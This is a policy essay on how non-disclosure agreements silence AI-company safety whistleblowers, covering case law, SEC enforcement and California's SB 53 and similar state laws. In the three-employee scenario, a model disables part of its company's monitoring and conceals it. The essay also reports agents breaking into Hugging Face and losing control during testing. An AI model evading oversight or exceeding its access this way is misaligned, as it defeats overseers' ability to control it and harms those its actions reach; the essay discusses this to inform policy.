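Worry about their careers seems to explain much of why AI staff stay silent. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared damage to their reputations. An ordinary NDA doesn't stop an employee from raising a concern with her own colleagues, so it is unlikely to explain this silence.

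Recent dismissals could easily add to the worry. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A similar dispute followed when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Staff who cannot tell which side is right may still decide it is safer not to object.

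Some AI insiders do raise concerns. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases, and says that anonymous reports through journalists now far outpace public ones. Anonymity protects a person from both a lawsuit and dismissal, so we can't tell from this preference which one insiders fear more. AIWI is also running an anonymous survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. It would be especially useful to know whether people with stricter contracts are less willing to speak than colleagues with similar jobs and equity.

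### From leases and harassment to AI safety

AI engineers differ from the people in these studies in ways that could make them either less or more likely to stay silent. Most participants in Furth-Matzkin's 397-person experiment earned less than $50,000 a year, and the ruined television was worth a few hundred dollars. An engineer at a leading AI company can afford a lawyer and has strong reason to hire one. But if she has $2 million in shares at stake, even a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $100,000, so she could understand the law and still decide not to risk speaking.

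Her lawyer may not be able to reassure her either, because an AI company's NDA may well be enforceable against someone who reveals a danger that breaks no law, particularly if she reveals it to a journalist. The lease clause, by contrast, was plainly void under Massachusetts law. If the NDA is enforceable, she stays silent because she understands her legal position, and the remedy would be to change the law.

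The harassment findings probably overstate what similar laws would do for AI safety. A worker who reviews her employer on Glassdoor describes her own experience, and the state laws left protection for trade secrets in place. The results of a failed safety test may include technical details that the company can plausibly call trade secrets. If only a few people have seen those results, the company may be able to identify who reported them anonymously.

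A worker who ignores a non-compete gets a better job. A safety report usually brings no such reward, so a weaker threat might be enough to prevent one. But an engineer who thinks a model could kill people has a stronger motive to speak than someone reviewing a bad manager. Broad NDAs probably suppress some safety reports, but none of the percentages above is a good estimate of how many.

### Does it help to tell people their rights?

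Telling people the law helped a great deal in Furth-Matzkin's last experiment, which had 405 participants. She told a randomly selected group that the landlord had to make repairs and could not escape liability through the lease. Among people who had signed the void clause, the share who would have paid for the television themselves fell from 22% to 5%, and the share who thought they would win in court rose from 25% to 74%. The remaining differences between the three versions of the lease were not statistically significant.

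Furth-Matzkin warns that people outside a laboratory may not absorb legal information so easily. Even tenants who understand their rights may worry that a court will enforce the clause anyway, or that a dispute will damage their relationship with the landlord. She cites an experiment by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, in which participants were reluctant to go to court over a clause even after being told it was legally questionable.

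Prescott and Starr ran a more realistic test by telling employees whether their own non-competes were enforceable. This changed what the employees believed and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions about taking a new job. This study is probably the better guide for AI companies, because the employees were thinking about real contracts with real employers.

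Notices of rights, such as those SB 53 requires, are therefore worth having because they correct false beliefs about the law, but they don't reduce the cost of a lawsuit or the risk to a career. Timing probably matters too, since engineers may forget a notice they received on their first day, just as recruiters can overlook a non-compete until their former employer mentions it. The lease experiments suggest putting the notice in the contract, next to the confidentiality clause, where an engineer will find it when she is deciding whether to report. The notice would also need to name the agencies she may contact, since the specialists GAO interviewed singled out NDAs that leave this unclear.

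## What makes a gag clause unenforceable?

A lawyer may not be able to give an engineer a clear answer about whether her NDA stops her from reporting a failed safety test. Often no statute covers the question, so a judge would have to decide it under the common law, which courts have built up through their own decisions. American courts usually enforce what competent adults agree to, but they make an exception when enforcement would harm the public.

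### How courts weigh a contract against public policy

The best-known statement of this exception is section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many judges follow although it doesn't bind them. According to RVCC's textbook chapter *Legality*, a term is unenforceable under this section if legislation makes it so, or if the interest in enforcing it is "clearly outweighed in the circumstances" by a public policy against enforcement.

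When there is no such legislation, the judge has to weigh the reasons for and against enforcing the term. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists three factors in favour: the parties' expectations, what someone would lose if the court refused, and any public interest in enforcing the term. Against enforcement, the judge considers how strong the opposing policy is, whether refusing to enforce the term would further that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely the misconduct is connected to the term.

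If the engineer sent her test result to a regulator, the company could point out that she accepted severance in return for her silence. It could also argue that the public is safer if details of a dangerous model stay secret. She could answer that a regulator can keep those details secret too, and that her silence would have hidden the danger from the people responsible for dealing with it.

Arguments like hers have done well when a clause kept information from a government agency. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.* (1996), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, considered settlements between a company and at least 11 employees who said they had suffered or witnessed sexual harassment. The employees had promised not to help the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which was investigating the company. One former employee told an investigator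 that she had relevant information but that her settlement barred her from sharing it.

The court reasoned that such promises could cripple an investigation, and that releasing employees from them would do little to discourage settlements because the employees' own claims would stay settled. It concluded that the promises were void to the extent that they barred communication with the EEOC.

Astra argued that the agency could subpoena anyone it wanted to hear from, but the court replied that employees should not have to wait for a subpoena. Astra also said that it now read its agreements as allowing some contact with the agency. The court held that this reinterpretation came too late. A court might likewise reject an AI company's defense of a broad NDA if the company said only after being challenged that it had never meant to stop safety reports.

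A California appeals court refused to enforce a similar clause in *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000). According to Trellis, a legal research service, the clause barred disclosure to any "administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency", and a broker admitted that its purpose was to stop a customer from disclosing. An AI company is unlikely to admit such a purpose, and would not have had one if it wrote its NDA to protect trade secrets.

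### Employees who take documents

Regulators want evidence, so whistleblowers often copy files before they report. Courts have been less sympathetic to this than to speaking with an agency.

After learning that General Dynamics C4 Systems would eliminate her job, Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data before she left. She brought a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, declined to adopt a public-policy exception that would have protected her from her confidentiality agreement, the National Law Review (2011) reports.

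Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, did better in *Erhart v. BofI Holding Inc* (2017), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. His contract forbade him to disclose the bank's confidential information "in any manner whatsoever". Erhart believed the bank had withheld information from the SEC, and he contacted the SEC and the bank's main regulator. He also sent files to his personal email account, copied others to a USB drive, and emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers. He said he wanted to protect evidence he feared the bank would destroy.

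Erhart sued for retaliation, and The New York Times covered the case. The share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. Within days the bank sued him for breach of contract, among other claims.

The bank asked the judge to reject 13 of Erhart's defences before trial. Four relied on laws that contain no whistleblower protection, and Erhart conceded those. The judge struck out two more as duplicates and allowed the other seven. Six of these relied on statutes that forbid retaliation, and the seventh relied on the common law. The judge treated all seven as versions of one argument, that enforcing the confidentiality agreement would be against public policy. The ruling let Erhart make that argument at trial but did not decide whether he was allowed to take the files.

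### Why the result is hard to predict

Another judge could easily have reached a different result on the same facts. The judge in Erhart's case noted that California courts decide these questions from "the circumstances of each particular case". In a 1992 decision, the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division quoted a treatise that describes the meaning of "public policy" as "vague and variable".

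Federal appeals courts have differed even on fairly standard terms. In 1987 the Fifth Circuit held that an employee cannot validly waive the right to file a charge with the EEOC, according to the National Law Review. In 1996 the First Circuit left that question open in Astra's case. It saw no urgent need to decide because the EEOC already had charges that allowed it to investigate.

The whistleblower also has to prove the defence. More than a year after Erhart answered the bank's complaint, he had learned only that most of his whistleblower defences could proceed. LawAI observes that even with a lawyer's help, whistleblowers often find it hard to predict whether the common law will protect them.

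An AI engineer might face more uncertainty than Erhart did. The First Circuit could rely on an anti-discrimination statute and the agency Congress had created to enforce it. If a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no law, a judge may find no comparable statute and perhaps no agency clearly responsible for the danger. The engineer would be asking the court to recognise a public policy that the legislature had not yet adopted.

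A legislature can avoid most of this by making the clause unenforceable by statute, as the other part of section 178 allows. Statutes can do this in several ways, which differ in how much they leave for a judge to decide.

### Retaliation bans and waiver bars

The weakest technique is a retaliation ban that doesn't mention contracts. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, forbids employers to punish workers for reporting hazards to OSHA. OSHA officials told GAO that they take no direct action against a restrictive NDA unless the employer uses it to retaliate. But if a settlement restricts reports to the government, OSHA will refuse to approve the terms and keep investigating the complaint.

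Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the SEC takes enforcement action against restrictive NDAs. Others have published opinions. In a 2023 memo, the FTC's competition bureau called contract terms that impede investigations "contrary to public policy and therefore unenforceable". An employee could show the memo to her lawyer, but it restates the common-law doctrine, which a judge would still have to apply.

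A retaliation ban can still help a whistleblower defend against a contract claim, as it did for Erhart. The ban is evidence that the legislature values the kind of report it protects, and a judge can weigh that against enforcing the NDA.

A stronger technique is to bar workers from waiving their statutory rights, as Congress did in 18 U.S.C. § 1514A and as the AWPA would do for AI workers. This works best against an actual waiver, such as BlueLinx's requirement that departing staff give up any SEC award. An engineer who signs an NDA promises to keep information secret without expressly giving up her statutory rights, so a judge would have to decide that enforcing the promise would take those rights away. Many judges probably would, if the statute plainly protected her report. The company could still argue that the statute protects only her job and doesn't bar a claim for breach of contract.

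### Declaring the clause void

A statute that declares a clause void removes that argument. California's Business and Professions Code section 16600 voids contracts that restrain people from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. It is best known for voiding non-competes, but courts have begun to apply it to secrecy clauses too.

Littler, an employment law firm, describes two recent examples. In 2024 a California appeals court refused to uphold a ban on disclosing or using any information about a company's customers. The contract didn't openly forbid competition, but the court found that the ban would make it "seemingly impossible" for former employees to compete. In 2025 a federal court in California relied on the same section to strike down a broad confidentiality clause.

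Hrdy and Seaman (Yale Law Journal, 2024) found that courts across the country were invalidating confidentiality agreements that work like non-competes. They propose that agreements reaching beyond trade secrets should be unenforceable by default, unless the employer proves that its agreement was reasonably related to protecting legitimately secret information. If courts adopted this rule, a whistleblower with a very broad NDA would no longer start with the burden of proof.

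An engineer in California could argue that a clause covering everything non-public about her employer's models effectively bars her from working for another developer, since she could hardly do that work without drawing on some of that information. She might win without the judge ever considering safety. But the argument is weaker against a narrowly drafted clause, which could still cover a failed safety test.

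When a gag clause is void, the company may still be able to sue under trade secret law, which applies whether or not anyone signed an NDA.

### Requiring a statement of rights in every NDA

Congress has used a different technique for federal employees. Since 1988, nearly every annual spending law has barred agencies from using federal money to "implement or enforce" an NDA that lacks a prescribed statement. The statement says the agreement doesn't change employees' rights to communicate with Congress or to report wrongdoing to an inspector general, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It also makes the laws behind those rights part of the agreement, so an employee accused of breaking her NDA could rely on the NDA itself in her defense.

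In August 2026 the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* reported that the agency was not complying with whistleblower protection requirements for NDAs. Nobody at the agency was in charge of NDAs, and it could not provide a list of them. The inspector general's staff searched its files and found five that the agency had written itself. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth contained outdated or incomplete language. Another five documents imposed secrecy without being labelled as NDAs, and none of them had the required statement about whistleblower protections. The inspector general's office had warned the agency about possible violations before starting the evaluation. The agency had not made the necessary changes then, but has now agreed to make them.

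The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found similar omissions outside the intelligence agencies, at the nuclear regulator. The commission emailed 1,379 employees about their rights in December 2024, but took about 13 months from the first request to publish a corrected version of one form.

Government Executive's *Watchdog* reports that the Trump administration is considering a standard NDA for the whole government. Members of both parties have criticised the idea because it might deter employees from reporting misconduct. However, a single form would be easier to check than the existing agreements, which nobody has counted.

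These rules protect government employees, not engineers at AI companies. A legislature could require the same statement in private NDAs, but a private company doesn't need federal money to enforce a contract, so the legislature would need another sanction, such as making an NDA without the statement unenforceable. The two agencies' experience suggests that it should also assign someone to check compliance.

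### Immunity for the disclosure

Immunity protects the person who discloses, whatever the contract's terms. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, grants immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)).

If the engineer suspects that her company has lied to investors about its safety tests, she can give the results to the SEC without facing a trade secret lawsuit or prosecution. She can also show them to a lawyer first to find out whether she may report.

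But LawAI points out that the immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so a dangerous test result alone is not enough. The provision also does not cover giving the results to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

The immunity also does not expressly cover claims for breach of an NDA. It applies to liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", and breach of an NDA is a contract claim. A judge might well refuse to enforce an NDA against a disclosure that Congress had protected, but the refusal would rest on public policy, which makes it uncertain. A legislature that wants to protect whistleblowers from both trade secret and contract claims should grant immunity from civil liability in general.

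### Forbidding companies to use the clause

Under most of these techniques, a company loses very little by keeping an invalid clause in its contracts. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in the Virginia Law Review, argues that a company drafting contracts for many unsophisticated people is much better placed than they are to know which terms are enforceable. He therefore wants the law to penalise companies for including terms that are clearly unenforceable.

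The SEC's Rule 21F-17 already limits gag clauses for reports of possible securities violations. The eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* states that "no person may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule exempts certain agreements about lawyers' work for their clients. It also allows SEC staff to speak directly with an employee who has contacted them, without the company's lawyers' permission.

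Because the rule applies to any "person", it covers more than employment contracts. The largest penalty, $18 million, was for agreements with customers. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) says that the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign confidential agreements when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. In the SEC's view, the agreements impeded hundreds of clients from reporting possible violations.

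The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) shows how a case proceeds. Between 2020 and 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer signed separation agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. Foot Locker began removing the term in March 2024, before it heard from the SEC, but missed some templates. After SEC staff contacted the company, it offered to settle, and the commission accepted. The commission then opened the case, made its findings and imposed the penalty in a single order, without a trial. Foot Locker did not admit the findings.

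Using the waiver was enough to violate the rule, even though the SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of it and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. Foot Locker had to stop violating the rule and pay $148,000 to the US Treasury. The order gave no money to the people who had signed, and did not itself require the company to tell them that the waiver was unlawful.

The penalty works out to $1,000 per agreement, and Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) suggests that the SEC may use that rate as a benchmark. That rate would hardly deter a company whose departing staff each hold equity worth millions of dollars.

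Penalties have sometimes been much larger. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over agreements that new employees signed between 2011 and 2019. The law firm Constantine Cannon reports that the agreements barred them from disclosing information to anyone outside the company, with exceptions such as company authorisation or a court order. Many AI companies' NDAs could be worded much the same way.

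The SEC has enforced the rule much less since early 2025. GAO found that by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over efforts to impede reporting, including a record 11 in the fiscal year that ended that September. Seven of those came on a single day, with combined penalties of more than $3 million, according to the National Law Review. In January 2025 the SEC settled with the investment firm Two Sigma, which had required departing staff to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Debevoise reports that the next settlement under the rule came 16 months later, with Foot Locker, and was the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins.

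The SEC has cut back on enforcement generally. It brought 583 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*, and 348 in fiscal 2026, according to the SEC (2026). This 40% fall was much less steep than the fall in whistleblower-rule cases. The SEC's annual whistleblower report for fiscal 2024 counted the cases brought under the rule, but the *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not mention them. Debevoise still expects the staff to pursue language that they consider clearly unlawful.

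Some lawyers also question whether Congress gave the SEC the power to adopt the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) found one federal decision from New York rejecting the challenge. The companies described here all settled, so no judge considered the challenge in their cases.

For AI workers, the rule's subject matter is a bigger limitation than its legal basis. It protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An AI company can comply by adding a sentence to its NDA that exempts reports to the SEC, while still forbidding its engineers to speak to anyone else.

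### One clause under each technique

Suppose the engineer's contract forbids her to disclose "any non-public information about the company's models to any third party", and she wants to tell a state regulator about the failed test. In each case in the table, a legislature has applied a single technique to reports of serious AI dangers, and her report qualifies as one.

| Technique | Before anyone speaks | After she reports | If the company sues her |
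|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | The clause looks binding, and her lawyer cannot be sure that it isn't. | The company can threaten to enforce the clause and may be able to fire her. | She must persuade a judge that public policy outweighs the contract. |
| Retaliation ban | The contract stays the same. | The company may not fire her for the report. | She can cite the ban as evidence of public policy, or argue that the lawsuit is retaliation. |
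| Bar on waiving rights | The wording stays, but a lawyer can tell her that it probably doesn't cover her report. | She keeps her statutory rights despite what she signed. | A judge will probably refuse to enforce the clause. |
| Void clause | The wording may stay, but it has no legal effect on her report. | She has broken no contract, but the company can fire her unless another law forbids it. | The contract claim fails, but a trade secret claim may continue. |
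| Required statement | She can read in the contract that she may report. | She can show the company its own wording if it threatens her. | The contract supports her defence. |
| Immunity from civil liability | The wording stays, but a lawyer can tell her that she will not be liable. | The company has no valid claim to threaten her with, but may be able to fire her. | The contract and trade secret claims both fail. |
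| Ban on using the clause | A regulator can penalise the company and order it to stop using the clause. | Threatening to enforce the clause is another violation. | The lawsuit is another violation, but a judge may still have to decide whether the clause is valid. |

If the engineer never consults a lawyer, only the required statement and the ban are likely to change what she reads in her contract, so those two techniques do the most to reduce the chilling effect. If the company has already sued her, immunity is more useful than a ban because she can rely on it in court without waiting for a regulator.

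A legislature can combine these techniques and has good reason to. A ban on using the clause would discourage companies from writing it, immunity would protect an engineer whose company wrote it anyway, and a retaliation ban would protect her job. California's SB 53 combines some of these protections for certain AI workers.

Without a state law of that kind, the existing federal provisions would do little for this engineer. Her company has broken no law that she knows of, so she can't use the immunity for disclosing trade secrets, and she has nothing about securities to report to the SEC. She would have to ask a judge to weigh her NDA against public policy.

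Even a statute that strongly overrides gag clauses may not settle whether a departing engineer can take the test logs with her. Erhart's contract required him to return every record containing confidential information when he left the bank, and an AI company could easily require the same. If the statute overrides only the ban on disclosure, the duty to return records remains, and an engineer who obeys it will have to describe the failed test from memory.

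## What do California and other states forbid AI developers to put in contracts?

California's SB 53 bans retaliation and certain gag clauses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law concerns transparency, but it also added a short chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. In FindLaw's text of the chapter, section 1107 contains the definitions and section 1107.1 contains the rules.

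### The two bans on contract terms

Under subdivision (a) of section 1107.1, a frontier developer "shall not make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers and violations to certain people. Because it includes "enforce", the ban applies to old contracts as well as new ones. A company did not break SB 53 by having an engineer sign a broad NDA in 2023, but it may not use that NDA now to stop her from making a protected report.

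Subdivision (a) also forbids a contract that "retaliates against" a covered employee for disclosing. The wording is odd because retaliation is something a company does. The California Legislature (2025), in its pre-vote analysis of the bill, described a ban on retaliation by the developer, which is surely what legislators meant. But the literal wording would help an employee whose contract cancels her shares if she speaks. A duty to give the company five days' notice before a report is harder to classify as retaliation, because it only delays her. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 avoids this difficulty by forbidding any action to "impede" a report.

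Subdivision (b) forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. Because section 1102.5 covers any violation of law, subdivision (b) extends beyond AI safety to matters such as tax fraud. But it only forbids developers to "enter into" such contracts, so a developer that enforced a 2023 NDA against an employee who reported tax fraud would not clearly break it. The employee would have to rely on section 1102.5 itself, which forbids employers to make or enforce rules and policies that prevent such reports but doesn't mention contracts.

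SB 53 doesn't declare any clause void. This probably matters little for reports under subdivision (a), since a judge is unlikely to enforce a clause that the statute forbids the company to enforce. Some clauses remain lawful, including arbitration agreements (Luskin, 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*).

### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of incident:

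- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their theft or alteration, if this causes injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

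According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, "covered employee" could be read broadly to include anyone in information security, because they help protect the model weights, or narrowly to include perhaps only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but says a court may have to decide.

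The definition also doesn't mention former employees. Someone signing an exit agreement will soon have no responsibilities at the company, and most of her opportunities to speak will come after she leaves. She could argue that she was a covered employee when she signed, so the company broke the law by entering into the agreement. A court might well accept that, but SB 53 would have been clearer if it had named former employees, whose exit agreements caused the scandal at OpenAI.

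According to LawAI, the protections apply only to employment contracts under California law. They are therefore no help to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### What she may report, and to whom

Subdivision (a) protects two kinds of report. The first concerns violations of SB 53's transparency rules, which require developers to publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how they manage it.

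The other kind concerns a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, to which a model materially contributes, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

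For either kind, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers but worries that the catastrophic-risk threshold will deter them, because nobody can calculate such harms precisely. It objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, though 49 deaths and two serious injuries would, because the statute counts both. The single-incident requirement may exclude more, such as a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate events over a year. A cyberattack of any size would not qualify under the second category if a human directed the model.

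The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this probably makes little difference, since the federal Attorney General would count as a federal authority. A more serious problem is that a member of Congress may not count as a federal authority.

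The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. An employee may still report a violation of law to it under section 1102.5, which protects disclosures to any government agency. But if the danger involves no violation of law, the employee must go to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act in that case.

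### The notice and the anonymous channel

Frontier developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can either post the notice in every workplace and send an equivalent to new hires and remote staff, or send it to each covered employee at least once a year and have her acknowledge it. The annual notice is better for an employee and worth keeping, because she can cite it as evidence if the company later argues that she was not covered.

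The law doesn't require the notice to appear in the NDA itself, and it doesn't require any notice to staff outside the covered group.

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share each report and the company's response with all officers and directors except those the report accuses. This gives the board information that managers might otherwise withhold.

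An employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that a company could therefore identify and punish someone who used the channel properly, leaving her without a claim under section 1107.1. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company to look for her identity, which may be easy to discover if only a dozen people work on the risk she describes.

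### Three employees

Suppose three people work for a large frontier developer in San Francisco. Each signed an NDA this year that forbids disclosing any non-public information to any third party.

A safety researcher discovers that an unreleased model, while doing routine coding work, disabled part of the company's monitoring and concealed the change. She fears that a more capable version could escape the company's control, and she wants to tell the Attorney General. She is a covered employee under any interpretation of the term. If she has logs and a credible explanation of how an escaped model could cause mass casualties, she probably has reasonable cause, which would make her gag clause unenforceable. A general expectation that future models will be dangerous probably isn't enough on its own to override the clause.

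She may not need to show a specific and substantial danger. Deception of this kind is a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and the company must report such an incident within 15 days. If she reasonably believes that the company missed the deadline, she can report that violation, and the company cannot enforce the clause to stop her.

A product engineer reads in his company's published safety report that a new model passed its tests for bioweapons risk, but he knows the company never finished them. His job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents, so neither contract ban in SB 53 covers him. He can still report the false statement to a government agency, because SB 53 makes such statements illegal and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. LawAI counts this as one of SB 53's main achievements. He needs reasonable cause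 to think the false statement was more than an honest mistake, since SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The product engineer's gag clause is probably unenforceable too. He could argue that an NDA the company gives to all its staff is a policy that section 1102.5 forbids, and that even if it isn't, public policy outweighs it. He should have a good chance, given how courts have treated contracts that hide information from agencies. But he would need a lawyer to tell him so, unlike the covered researcher, who can read it in the statute.

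Another safety researcher has the same evidence of concealed tampering but wants to give it to a journalist. Neither section voids her gag clause, because journalists are not among the permitted recipients. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The company could sue her for breach of contract and probably dismiss her. She could ask a judge to weigh the public interest, but the company would reply that she could have gone to the Attorney General. SB 53 also doesn't stop the company from forbidding her to criticise it in public.

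### How the bill became narrower

The legislature's analysis lists 13 recent changes to the version of 5 September 2025, including one that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, by Winshell (2025), reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

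A safety researcher with evidence of a catastrophic risk has gained a real right, so "illusion" is too strong a word in her case. The word is fairer for her colleagues who work on other things.

Some of the other amendments also narrowed the contract ban, though less visibly. Subdivision (a) protects reports that a developer has broken the transparency rules, so weakening those rules leaves employees with less to report. The amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that cause actual harm and added the exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies had to set up an anonymous channel.

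The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the whistleblower provisions. They argued that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, especially in research, where experts disagree about what is risky. They also said existing law already covered AI. That law covered reports of legal violations, but the new protection matters most when no law has been broken. The groups cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of danger to the public, although that statute is about fraud.

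Anthropic supported the bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its provisions. The company has also reportedly lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, so its position seems to vary from bill to bill.

### Which companies must comply, and what happens if they don't

LawAI found in January 2026 that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was a large one. That count is almost certainly out of date. Anthropic called itself a frontier AI developer in its letter supporting the bill, but the law defines the term by computing power, which companies rarely publish. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, still treats which companies such laws should cover as one of California's early design choices.

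From January 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and will publish a list of those that have filed. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's, so the list may give employees an easier way to check whether California's law covers their employer.

The fine for breaking the contract ban is small. LawAI puts the maximum for whistleblower violations at $10,000 each, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes. A company could dispute whether even that fine applies, because it comes from section 1102.5 and section 1107.1 has no fine of its own. SB 53 also has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't cover gag clauses. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) shows that it applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish required documents, make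 false statements, fail to report incidents or ignore their own frameworks. The stronger deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee, who can seek an injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins.

No such lawsuit over a gag clause appears to have become public. Disputes about SB 53 so far have concerned its transparency rules. In February, the watchdog group Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Mission Local reports. A LawAI commentary called it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered existing reporting laws.

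OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. If legislators put that duty in the transparency rules, covered employees could report any breach of it, so the law would override gag clauses in more cases.

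California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under unfair competition and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Days earlier, advocacy groups had sued five AI companies to halt development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

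An OpenAI safety researcher who knew about the undisclosed incidents could be very useful to the Attorney General. She might not be able to show a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, so subdivision (b), the shorter and less noticed of the two bans, would help her more. If she reasonably believed that OpenAI had broken the unfair competition law, section 1102.5 would protect her report, and subdivision (b) would forbid OpenAI to make her sign a contract preventing it.

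### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

Illinois and Connecticut have since adopted their own rules on AI developers' contracts. New York also passed a frontier AI law, but the state relies on its general whistleblower statute to protect employees.

| State | Contract terms it forbids | Dangers employees can report when no law is broken | Penalty for a forbidden term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
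| California | Terms that prevent protected disclosures | Catastrophic risks | Up to $10,000, on LawAI's reading | January 2026 |
| Illinois | Terms that prevent protected disclosures | Catastrophic risks and some lesser public dangers | None listed | January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Terms that let the company punish protected reports | Catastrophic risks, defined more narrowly | Up to $1,000 | October 2026 |
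| New York | None specific to AI developers | Substantial and specific public dangers | None | General statute already in force |

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies both of California's contract bans almost word for word. It also adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients, which fills the gap in California's list.

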